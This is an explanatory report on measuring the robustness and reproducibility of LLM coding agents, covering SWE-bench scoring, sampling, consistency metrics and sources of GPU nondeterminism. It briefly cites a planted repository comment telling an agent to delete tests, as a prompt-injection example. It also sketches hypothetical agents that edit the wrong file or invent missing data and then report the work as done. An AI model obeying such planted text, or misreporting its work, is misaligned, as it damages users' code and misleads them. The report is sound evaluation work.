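# Robustness and Reproducibility of LLM-Based Coding Agents

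## Coding agents, their runs and the tests that score them

A coding agent is a language model together with a program that lets it read the files of a software project, run commands and change code over many steps. A user makes a request, often a bug report, and the agent works until it has edited the files or has a question for the user. Examples include the commercial agents Codex CLI, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, and the open-source agents SWE-agent and OpenHands.

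Robustness and reproducibility both matter to anyone who relies on a coding agent. Robustness is how reliably the agent behaves correctly when the request is faulty or its environment fails. Reproducibility is how consistently it gives the same result for the same task under the same settings. The usual benchmark scores measure neither, because they count how many well-formed tasks an agent solves, usually with one attempt at each.

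### One run from request to patch

Django, a web framework written in Python, has a Paginator class that splits a long list into pages. One request to the project was to let programs loop over a paginator page by page, which in Python takes a short method named `__iter__`. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave this request to an agent that combined Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model, with nano-agent, their own small scaffold. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the instructions and tools and feeds the results back.

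A run begins with a prompt, which the scaffold builds from general instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. Codex CLI adds the current directory, the type of shell and a list of the folders that the agent may write to (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). The model then produces text. In the Django run, this text began with reasoning that the class was probably in Django's core and that the first step was to find it. A tool call followed, which is a structured piece of text that names a tool and its arguments. Here the tool was `shell` and the argument was a command to search the directory `django/core/`.

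The model cannot execute anything, so the scaffold read the call, ran the search, appended the output to the prompt and sent the longer prompt back to the model. The model's next output therefore depended on the search results. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a message to the user with no further tool call, which ends the run. Bjarnason and colleagues counted 1.88 million tool calls in 60,000 runs, or about 31 per run.

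In the Django run, the agent's search led it to read the code around the class carefully, and it put the new method in the right place. A patch is a text file that records the difference between the files before and after a run by listing the lines to remove and the lines to add. A separate program applied the patch from the Django run to a clean copy of Django and ran the project's tests, which passed.

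The complete ordered record of a run is its trajectory. Bjarnason and colleagues write it as

$$\tau = C_1 \oplus (G_1 \oplus R_1) \oplus \cdots \oplus (G_K \oplus R_K)$$

where $C_1$ is the first prompt, $G_k$ the text that the model generates at step $k$, $R_k$ the response of the tool, and $\oplus$ simply joins one piece to the next. Everything to the left of a given point is input for what comes at that point. This holds for scaffolds that keep the full history. Codex, for one, replaces a long history with a shorter substitute once it passes a size limit, and from then on the model works from the substitute. Terms also differ between publishers: Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has "trial" for a run, "transcript" for a trajectory and "agent harness" for a scaffold.

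### Model, scaffold, tools and environment

Four things took part in the Django run, and each of them can change while the others stay as they are.

Reports of results often name only the model, but the scaffold also matters a good deal. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and found that seven rely mainly on a loop like the one above. Others follow a fixed sequence of stages or search through a tree of candidate patches. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on nano-agent and 34.9% of the same tasks on another scaffold, R2E-Gym. The two scaffolds differ in several ways, including the limit on tool calls per run (500 for nano-agent, 100 for R2E-Gym), so the gap can't be attributed to any one feature, but it does show that a score reflects the model and scaffold together.

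Tools are the commands that the scaffold offers to the model. Rombaut counted between 0 and 37 per scaffold. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to compare a plain Linux shell with its own set of commands designed for language models, including a file search with short summaries and an editor that discards edits that introduce syntax errors. The agent solved 11% of 300 tasks with the plain shell and 18% with the special commands. The model is now old, but the comparison isolates the effect of the interface better than most.

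The environment is whatever the tools act on, such as the state of the repository, the version of Python, the installed packages and the network, if the agent can access it. Old code often needs old packages, so SWE-bench, the benchmark discussed below, provides a separate installation for each release version of each project.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model produces its text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each has a number in the model's vocabulary. From all the tokens so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ that could come next. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

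$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

In a simplified example, the text so far is "Let me" and only two tokens can come next, "search" and "check", with made-up scores of 2.0 and 1.0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39 and 2.72, so "search" has a probability of 73% and "check" 27%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 doubles both them and the gap between them, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. At 0.2 they are 99.3% and 0.7%. A temperature of 2 brings them closer together, to 62% and 38%.

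At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Many experimenters choose this setting because in theory it removes chance, but in practice repeated runs still produce different outputs.

Two further settings shorten the list of candidates before the draw: top_k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Model makers recommend different values. Bjarnason and colleagues followed them in half of their experiment, using a temperature of 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 0.2 for Devstral-2 and 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding.

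Users can no longer choose the sampling settings on some commercial models. A post in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message indicating that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature, top_p and top_k as settings that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores. Testers who repeat a task on these models therefore have to use the provider's fixed sampling settings.

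### How SWE-bench scores a patch

The oracle is whatever decides whether the result of a run is correct. It can be a test suite, a human reviewer or a second language model with a list of criteria. For coding agents it is mostly a test suite, and SWE-bench is the most common source of these suites.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They collected about 93,000 pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code, and kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and dropped every case that failed to install or in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

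Each task consists of the issue text, the repository as it stood before the fix, and two lists of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they check for the problem described in the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the fix, and they check that what already worked still works. The agent is given the issue text and the repository. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) notes that the agent cannot see the scoring tests.

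To score a patch, the benchmark's program goes through these steps:

1. It resets the repository to its state before the fix and installs the project.
2. It adds the developer's tests.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not apply, even after an automatic repair, the score is 0.
4. It runs the tests and compares the results with the two lists.

The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the results counts as a failure. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old behaviour therefore gets the same score as an empty patch. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) follows the same rule and describes the official scoring service as fully reproducible, since it runs every patch in a fixed container. If that is right and the tests themselves are stable, a difference in score between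 two runs comes from the patches the agent wrote.

A task can also count as "resolved" when the patch breaks something else in the code, because the score uses only tests from the test files that the developer edited for the fix. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

SWE-bench has several variants. SWE-bench Lite, which Yang and colleagues used to compare their tools, has 300 tasks with more self-contained bugs and is cheaper to run. SWE-bench Verified, which Bjarnason and colleagues used, has 500 tasks that OpenAI released after three professional developers had checked each one. According to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), this selection was meant to remove tasks with vague issues, misleading tests or fragile installations. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists other versions that cover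 Java and other languages, issues with images, and longer and harder tasks (SWE-bench Pro). Scores have risen steeply since the 2023 paper, in which the best model solved 1.96% of the original tasks. Anthropic says scores on Verified rose from 40% to more than 80% within a year.

The share of tasks that an agent resolves is its resolve rate, and papers usually report it under the name pass@1, the probability that a single run solves a task. If an agent attempts each of $N$ tasks $m$ times and solves task $i$ in $c_i$ of those runs, the estimate is

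$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{m}$$

Most papers set $m$ to 1, as Bjarnason and colleagues point out. Each task then contributes either 0 or 1, whatever its true success rate.

### What the score leaves out

Two agents can have the same pass@1 but differ in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose both have a pass@1 of 50% on 500 tasks, but one solves the same 250 every time and never solves the rest, while the other has an even chance on each task. A user who repeats a successful request would succeed again with the first agent, but only half the time with the second. One run per task would give the agents similar scores, so testers need repeated runs to tell them apart, using measures such as pass@k (at least one of $k$ runs succeeds) and pass^k (all $k$ succeed).

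Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on SWE-bench Lite and found that the average changed little while the outcomes of single tasks changed considerably. In *AgentLens* (2026), five identical runs of an agent with the model GLM-5.1 gave an overall quality score with a standard deviation of 0.94 points out of 100. Of the 32 test scenarios behind that score, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Half is probably a high figure, because the evaluators deliberately picked a middling model that would show variation. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, found a lower figure. Two of its test conditions were identical up to the end of the first attempt, both at temperature 0, yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one and failed in the other. With a second model, 104 of 820 tasks did.

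The score is even less informative about how agents handle malformed tasks, because benchmark builders try to exclude them. Every SWE-bench task has a known solution and a working installation, and SWE-bench Verified also removed unclear issues. Faulty tasks that remain tend to distort the score. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests expected it at a particular path, so an agent could do everything requested and still fail.

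The Django request illustrates poor reproducibility. Bjarnason and colleagues ran it more than once with the same model and scaffold at temperature 0, and two of the runs had identical first 93 tokens. At token 94, the successful run continued with "Let me check" and the other with "Let me search". The successful run then searched all of `django/core/`, while the other searched only `paginator.py`. That was the right file, but the other run's agent inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the syntax and made the tests fail. With one run per task, this task would have been recorded as solved or unsolved depending on which of the two runs the researchers had.

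Suppose a robustness test includes a request to correct the rounding in `billing/tax.py`, in a repository that has no such file. The agent searches for the file and finds nothing. In such a case, SWE-agent's scaffold reports that the command ran successfully and produced no output, which a model could easily misread as a successful search. The agent may then create a new `tax.py` that no other part of the program uses, or change the rounding in a similar-looking file, and report that the work is done. It may also stop and ask which file the user meant. Bolin mentions a question of this kind as an ordinary way for a run to end, and here it is the best one, unless the repository makes the intended file obvious. Under the rules of SWE-bench, it would score 0, because a run without a patch leaves the FAIL_TO_PASS tests failing. A robustness test therefore needs an oracle that can accept a question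 as the correct result.

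## What robustness and reproducibility mean for a coding agent

### The engineering definition of robustness

Software engineers defined robustness long before coding agents existed. The engineering association IEEE (1990), in its glossary 610.12, described it as the degree to which software "can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions", a definition that Shahrokni and Feldt (2013) quote in their review of robustness research. The standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 replaced the glossary in 2010, and *Robustness (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online guide to systems engineering, attributes the same wording to the newer standard.

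A later edition of the standard gives some guidance on the "stressful" half of the definition by describing stress testing as testing with more load than the specified capacity or fewer resources than the specified minimum (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017). For a coding agent, such conditions might include a full disk, too little memory to run the test suite, or a history close to the model's size limit.

Other definitions require a system to maintain its level of performance. arc42, an online collection of quality definitions, quotes one from ISO 25059, a standard for AI systems, in which a robust system maintains its level of correctness under any circumstances. The two approaches can lead to different judgements of the same agent. An agent that solves 10% of tasks whether or not its tools work has maintained its level, but it rarely functions correctly. Another agent might solve 80% of tasks normally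 and, when its tools fail permanently, stop and explain the problem. It completes fewer tasks in that condition, but stopping is correct. The IEEE wording suits coding agents better because it allows for correct behaviour other than finishing the task.

It was written with simpler programs in mind, though. A parser for JSON, a common text format for data, has a grammar that determines whether any text is valid. If a closing brace is missing, the parser should reject the text with an error message, and any two testers would agree on that.

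A request in English can be grammatical and still be invalid. For example, "Correct the rounding in `billing/tax.py`" is a valid request only if the repository has that file. For an agent, an invalid input is a request, file or tool result that breaks an assumption the task depends on. Whoever writes a robustness test has to state the assumption and decide what the agent should do when that assumption is false.

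The classical definition of reliability is similarly hard to apply to agents, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified time under specified conditions. To calculate it, they need an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands on the system and a fixed set of operating conditions, all of which are currently missing for agents.

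### Invalid inputs and unfamiliar wording

Errors in a coding agent's input can come from the user's request, the repository or the result of a tool. The model reads the repository through tools, so errors from the last two can look alike to it, but they need different remedies. Retrying may well fix a search that timed out, but it won't fix a broken file.

Each of these channels can also carry valid input in an unfamiliar form. The table gives examples of both kinds, with the correct behaviour for each.

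| Channel | Invalid input | Correct behaviour | Valid input in another form | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | It names a file that does not exist, or makes two demands that conflict | Repair it if the intended meaning is obvious; otherwise ask, or refuse if nothing can satisfy it | The same request in different words | Continue |
| Repository | A configuration file has a syntax error that stops the tests | Repair it if the task requires and permits this; otherwise leave it and report it | Different variable names or code layout | Continue |
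| Tool result | A search times out or returns only part of its output | Retry or use another tool; report it if the information is still missing | The same results in a different order | Continue |

An agent refuses a task by ending the run without changes and giving the reason. Refusing is right when no version of the task is possible, for example when a user wants to change the source code of a library that the repository holds only in compiled form. Asking is better when the request has several plausible meanings that lead to different code. If a user asks for a change to the rounding code in `billing/tax.py`, but that file doesn't exist and the project's only rounding code is in `billing/taxes.py`, the agent can repair the request by working on the second file.

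In most of these cases, the agent should also tell the user what it did. An agent that edits `taxes.py` without saying so has probably guessed the right file, but a user who meant another one needs to know about the guess. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) give retrying, switching tools and explaining the problem to the user as examples of recovery from tool failures. They suggest deliberately causing failures and measuring the share that an agent handles appropriately.

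Asking questions can also delay the work. A user who leaves an agent working overnight and finds an unnecessary question in the morning has lost a night's work. An agent that asked about everything would do well on a test made up entirely of ambiguous requests, so the test should also include clear requests that the agent should carry out without asking.

The two kinds of input need different oracles. Rewording a valid request should not change the result, so testers can reuse the original test suite. An invalid request has no original result to preserve, so a person has to judge whether the agent was right to ask a question, repair the request or refuse. Tests of rewording therefore take much less work to build.

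### Accidents and attacks

A comment in a repository might read "delete the old tests before you start". A developer may have left it for a colleague, or an attacker may have planted it hoping an agent would obey, which is called prompt injection. An agent that complies does the same damage in either case.

Accidental faults in an agent's input occur without regard to its weaknesses, so a tester can collect a sample of them and estimate how often the agent fails. An attacker, by contrast, searches for those weaknesses. If an agent mishandles one in 1,000 phrasings of a request, ordinary users will seldom come across it, but an attacker who has found it can use it every time. A 99.9% success rate on accidental faults is therefore good for ordinary users, but it is only weak evidence that the agent is secure.

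Robustness here covers accidents and ordinary variation, not attacks. Rabanser and colleagues limit their measurements in the same way, though they note that attacks can affect every aspect of reliability they measure.

### What counts as the same result

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) distinguishes three ways to confirm an experimental result. A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same setup, reproducible if a different team gets it with the same setup, and replicable if a different team gets it with its own setup. Researchers who run Codex CLI five times on one task are testing repeatability. A second laboratory tests reproducibility if it uses the same scaffold, model and tasks, and replicability if it checks the finding with its own scaffold.

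Papers on agents seldom follow this terminology. Rabanser et al. and Mohammadi et al. both use "consistency" for what the ACM calls repeatability. This report uses "reproducibility" in the broader sense introduced earlier, regardless of who repeats the task.

"The same result" can mean at least five things:

1. **Tokens:** the model generates exactly the same text.
2. **Trajectory:** the agent takes the same actions in the same order, even if the model's reasoning between them differs.
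3. **Patch:** the agent removes and adds the same lines.
4. **Program behaviour:** the patched programs respond in the same way to every input.
5. **Test outcome:** the same tests pass.

Take a Python function that calculates an average and crashes on an empty list:

```python
def mean(values):
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a function return 0 when it is given an empty list. In one run the agent adds `if not values: return 0` at the top of the function, and in another it adds `if len(values) == 0: return 0`. The project's tests try an empty list and the list `[2, 4]`, and both versions pass. The two runs have the same test outcome but different patches. The programs also behave differently if other code passes in `None`, Python's value for "nothing", because the first version returns 0 and the second crashes. A third run might produce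 the first version plus a comment, which would be a new patch with the same behaviour as the first.

Two runs that agree on an item high on the list usually agree on the items below it, but there are exceptions. Two runs can issue the same command and get different output if the command prints the time. The same patch can pass its tests one day and fail them the next if a test depends on the network.

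The right level depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to replay a run exactly to study it needs the same tokens, while an auditor checking how an agent reached its result cares about the trajectory. Most users care about the program's behaviour. Benchmarks record test outcomes as a proxy for behaviour, but these can miss differences in it, as with `None` above.

### Four dimensions and twelve measures

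Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing judge reliability. They found four recurring concerns and devised twelve measures for them:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent behaves the same way in repeated runs under identical conditions.
- **Robustness** is whether it keeps working when conditions depart from normal.
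- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks rules, such as a ban on destructive operations, and how serious the consequences are.

Reproducibility as defined above corresponds to the first. Its main measure is outcome consistency:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{2c_i}{m} - 1\right)^2$$

As in the formula for pass@1, $N$ is the number of tasks, and the agent solves task $i$ in $c_i$ of $m$ runs. The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result. For a success rate of $p$, it is $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the quotient from 1 gives $1 - 4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$.

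A task therefore scores 0 if the agent solves it half the time, 0.64 if the agent solves it 90% of the time, and 1 if the agent always or never solves it. Of the two agents described earlier that each solve half of 500 tasks, the one that always solves the same 250 has an outcome consistency of 1, and the one with an even chance on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.

With only a few runs, the measure makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent can't succeed in exactly half of five runs, so the lowest possible score for a task is 0.04, for two or three successes. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average. For a true success rate $p$ and $m$ runs, the average excess is $4p(1-p)/m$, so it shrinks as testers add runs. Figures from an early preprint of the paper may be wrong, because it contained an error in this calculation,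 which the researchers corrected after readers pointed it out.

Two measures compare trajectories by their action types. The first compares how often each type occurs. The second compares their order by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one. Suppose an agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and reads, searches, edits and tests in the next. The first measure gives 1 because the frequencies are identical, and the second gives 0.5 because two of the four actions are substituted. Another measure compares the cost and time of repeated runs.

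Robustness has three measures of the same form, one each for faults, changes in the environment and rewordings of the prompt. For faults it is

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the share of tasks solved under normal conditions and $\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}$ the share solved while the researchers make tools fail. An agent that drops from 60% to 48% scores 0.8. One that rises from 60% to 63% scores 1, since the formula cuts off anything higher, which also means that chance alone tends to pull the average score below 1.

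These ratios follow the "maintain your level" idea of robustness, so they share its weakness. If a tool fails permanently and the agent says so, the run counts as a failure, just like a run in which the agent invents the missing data. The three measures also cover only some of the inputs in the table above. They include failed tool results, reformatted tool results and reworded requests, but not invalid requests or faulty repositories.

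To measure predictability, the researchers compare the agent's stated confidence with its results. For example, they check whether it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it claims 80% confidence. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%.

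### The experiment and its findings

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, neither of which is a coding benchmark. From GAIA they used 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

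They ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. To test robustness, they had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and data formats in the tools' interfaces. After each task the agent rated its own confidence. A language model judged the safety violations.

Overall reliability improved only slightly across the two years of releases and lagged behind accuracy. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, which often failed tasks they had solved in an earlier run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this may be because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Across runs, the agents chose similar types of action but in different orders, and their use of tokens and computing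 time varied widely, most of all on GAIA.

The robustness results were less expected. Most models scored near the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed, yet many did noticeably worse when a request was only reworded. The high scores apply only to the faults the group injected, which it describes as a subset of those agents meet in practice. Calibration, the match between confidence and success rate, improved in recent models. The ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

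Coding agents could be more or less consistent than the agents the Princeton group tested. They can often run a test suite and correct a bad step, which may bring different trajectories to the same outcome. Their runs can also be long, which gives small differences more chances to change the outcome. The group used one scaffold per benchmark and plans to extend the tests to Claude Code and Codex. Its findings so far are a reason to measure these properties in coding agents, but they don't show how coding agents would score.

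### Hard cases for the definitions

An agent can be perfectly reproducible and still be useless. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave eight combinations of scaffold and model 188 requests to improve Python code without changing what it does, for example by adding documentation or handling errors better. For each revision that preserved the required behaviour, the study counted how many more coding rules it satisfied than the original code. It repeated every task five times.

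If agents were ranked only by how little their results varied between runs, mini-SWE-agent (a successor to SWE-agent) with GPT-4.1 would come first, even though its average improvement was 0.0 in all five runs. That average covers only the revisions that passed the checks, which were 4.8% of the valid outputs, or about nine per run. Codex's average improvement varied between 12.4 and 13.4, and 62.7% to 68.6% of its valid outputs passed the checks.

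The same is true of Rabanser and colleagues' formulas. An agent that fails every task in every run has an outcome consistency of 1, and its fault robustness is undefined because the formula divides by an accuracy of zero. Readers therefore need to consider reproducibility together with the success rate. The measure pass^k combines the two, so an agent that always fails scores 0. Consistent failure still has some value because developers can reproduce the fault when they look for its cause, and users learn which tasks not to give the agent.

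In the opposite case, an agent writes a different correct patch every time, so its test outcomes are fully reproducible even though its patches never are. Xue and colleagues show how much two acceptable patches can differ, although theirs come from different agents. Claude Code and Codex were each asked to add type annotations and short descriptions to a file called `debug.py`. Claude Code wrote detailed descriptions and satisfied four more of the 19 documentation rules than the original file did, while Codex wrote brief ones and satisfied two more. Both revisions passed the behaviour checks.

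Such variety matters little to a user who needs one patch. It matters more to a team that regenerates code automatically, because reviewers get a new set of changes after every run, even when nothing has gone wrong. They also can't assume that the new patch behaves like the old one in cases the tests don't cover.

An agent's robustness can vary between runs. Suppose an agent receives the request about the missing `billing/tax.py` five times. In three runs it asks which file the user means, and in the other two it creates a useless new file. A single run would have made it look either robust or not robust. It is more accurate to say that it handled this input correctly in 60% of runs, with an outcome consistency of 0.04.

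### Whether capable agents still need separate tests

One objection to measuring reliability separately from capability is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that succeeds every time is consistent by definition, but reply that current models are far from that point and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

Their formula shows how much consistency capability guarantees. If an agent's average success rate is $a$, its outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2a-1)^2$, the value it takes when every task has the same success rate. At an average of 60% the minimum is 0.04, so the agent could be almost anywhere between random and fully consistent. At 80% the minimum is 0.36, and at 95% it is 0.81. The objection therefore gets stronger as scores rise, but the remaining inconsistency can still matter to someone who uses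 the agent unattended. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on each task and failures are independent, it completes 20 tasks without a failure only 36% of the time.

The objection is weaker for robustness, because an agent could have a high success rate on well-formed tasks and still mishandle every malformed one. Training that rewards only completed patches might even teach an agent to produce a patch when it should ask a question.

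A second objection is that variety is often useful. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a brainstorming tool should not return the same ideas every time. They allow users to leave trajectory consistency out of the score when flexibility matters more than an audit trail. In programming, too, a user may want to see several designs before choosing one.

Variation between runs can also raise the chance of success when a test suite or reviewer can reliably identify a correct patch. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task and its runs are independent, three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one correct patch. A user who runs the agent once, without a test suite or reviewer, has only a 50% chance. An agent that fails the task the same way every time gains nothing from further attempts.

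## Why the same request can produce different text

The two Django runs described earlier had the same prompt, model and scaffold and a temperature of 0, yet their text differed at token 94. Some of the things that can cause such a difference are settings the operator chooses, such as the temperature. Others arise in the server's arithmetic, which the operator may have no way to see.

### Random draws and seeds

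At any temperature above 0, we should expect the same request to produce different texts, because the software uses a random number between 0 and 1 to choose each token. In the earlier example at a temperature of 1, "search" had a probability of 0.731 and "check" had a probability of 0.269. A random number below 0.731 gives "search", and a higher one gives "check".

A formula generates these numbers from a starting value, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same series. Fixing the seed should make the draw repeatable, but only if the probabilities also stay the same. Suppose the random number is 0.7310. If the probability of "search" is 0.7311 in one run and 0.7309 in the next, the same seed gives two different tokens.

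Requests that share a server can also affect each other's random numbers. SGLang and vLLM are open-source inference engines, the programs that run a model and answer requests to it. SGLang's developers describe their solution in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The engine computes a separate random amount $g_i$ for each token from the request's own seed, adds it to the token's score and takes the highest total:

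$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the score, $T$ the temperature and $u_i$ a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the seed and the input. With $g_i$ in this form, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. In practice, seeded outputs can still change. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that SGLang's seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request on the server used greedy decoding or top_p, but stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling.

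### Rounding and nearly tied tokens

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but Ouyang and colleagues (2023) reported in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* that ChatGPT could still return different code for the same task. Atil and colleagues (2024) found similar variation in other models and tasks in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. Neither study established the cause, which later work traced largely to rounding.

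A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each addition to fit. As a result, $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$. If a program adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change which token the model picks, because the computer rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three significant digits, and the score of "search" is the sum of 10.0 and four terms of 0.04. If it adds the small terms to 10.0 one at a time, each result of 10.04 rounds back to 10.0, so the score is 10.0. If it adds the small terms together first, it gets 0.16, and 10.16 rounds to 10.2. With a score of 10.1 for "check", greedy decoding picks "check" in the first case and "search"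 in the second.

Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, recorded a case with Qwen3-8B. At step 280 of an answer, one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. This difference of 0.125 is the smallest possible change for a number of this size in BF16, the 16-bit format in which many models run.

Such errors leave most tokens unchanged because the model usually scores one token well above the rest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the two highest scores at 2.6 million positions in texts from three models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. At about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1, so the top token was at most about 10% more probable than the next.

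Their figures also show why a few close calls are enough. When they moved a model to a different type of GPU, the chip that does the arithmetic, the gap typically shifted by 0.063. They write the chance that a shift of size $|\Delta|$ changes a token, and the chance that a text of $L$ tokens changes somewhere, as

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[P(g < |\Delta|)\big], \qquad P(\text{text changes}) = 1-(1-p)^L$$

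where $g$ is the gap. The factor of one half is there because only a shift in one direction reverses the order. For small gaps, $P(g<x)$ is roughly proportional to $x$. With a factor of 0.1, in the middle of the range they measured, a shift of 0.063 gives $p \approx 0.3\%$. That is small, but a text of 300 tokens then has a 61% chance of changing. The formula's predictions were typically 1.5 times the measured rates, so it is a rough guide. It fits an observation by Atil and colleagues that longer outputs are less consistent.

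### Other requests on the same server

Because of rounding, a different order of addition can change a token, but researchers disagree about why the order would differ between two identical requests. A common explanation is that a GPU has many cores working in parallel, and whichever finishes first adds its result first. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave this explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. Horace He disputed it in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), quoting their passage as an example of an incomplete account.

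He's first piece of evidence is a short program that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets an identical result every time, despite the parallel work. The order in which parallel operations finish affects the result only in programs that use an operation called an atomic add, and computing a model's next token normally involves none. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore return the same answers.

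A server groups requests from many users into a batch and computes their next tokens together, because a GPU works most efficiently when all its cores are busy. The requests in the batch change constantly. Suppose the GPU has to add 1,000 numbers for each request. With 500 requests, each core can add all the numbers for one request in order. With only a few requests, most cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum across four cores and then add the partial results. The total is mathematically the same, but the numbers are added in a different order, which changes the rounding.

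Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't see. According to this explanation, varying load is the main reason that hosted models give different answers to the same request at temperature 0.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

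The argument doesn't cover every kernel. Qi and colleagues found variation on an H100 GPU with a batch of one, where no other request could interfere. One of their set-ups produced two different texts in four runs of the same prompt. The variation stopped when they switched off the attention kernels from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. A tester who runs one request at a time therefore still has to check that the output repeats.

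Coding agents face another effect of this kind. As an agent's history grows, the engine saves time by storing intermediate results for the part it has already processed. Whether those results are still in memory depends partly on other traffic. Text that the model generated one token at a time in one step also becomes part of the prompt in the next, and the engine may group the sums differently in the two cases. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases using Llama-3.1-8B in vLLM's normal mode and found identical scores in only 53 of 384 comparisons. When the engine reused stored results, the scores were identical in 3 of 14 comparisons.

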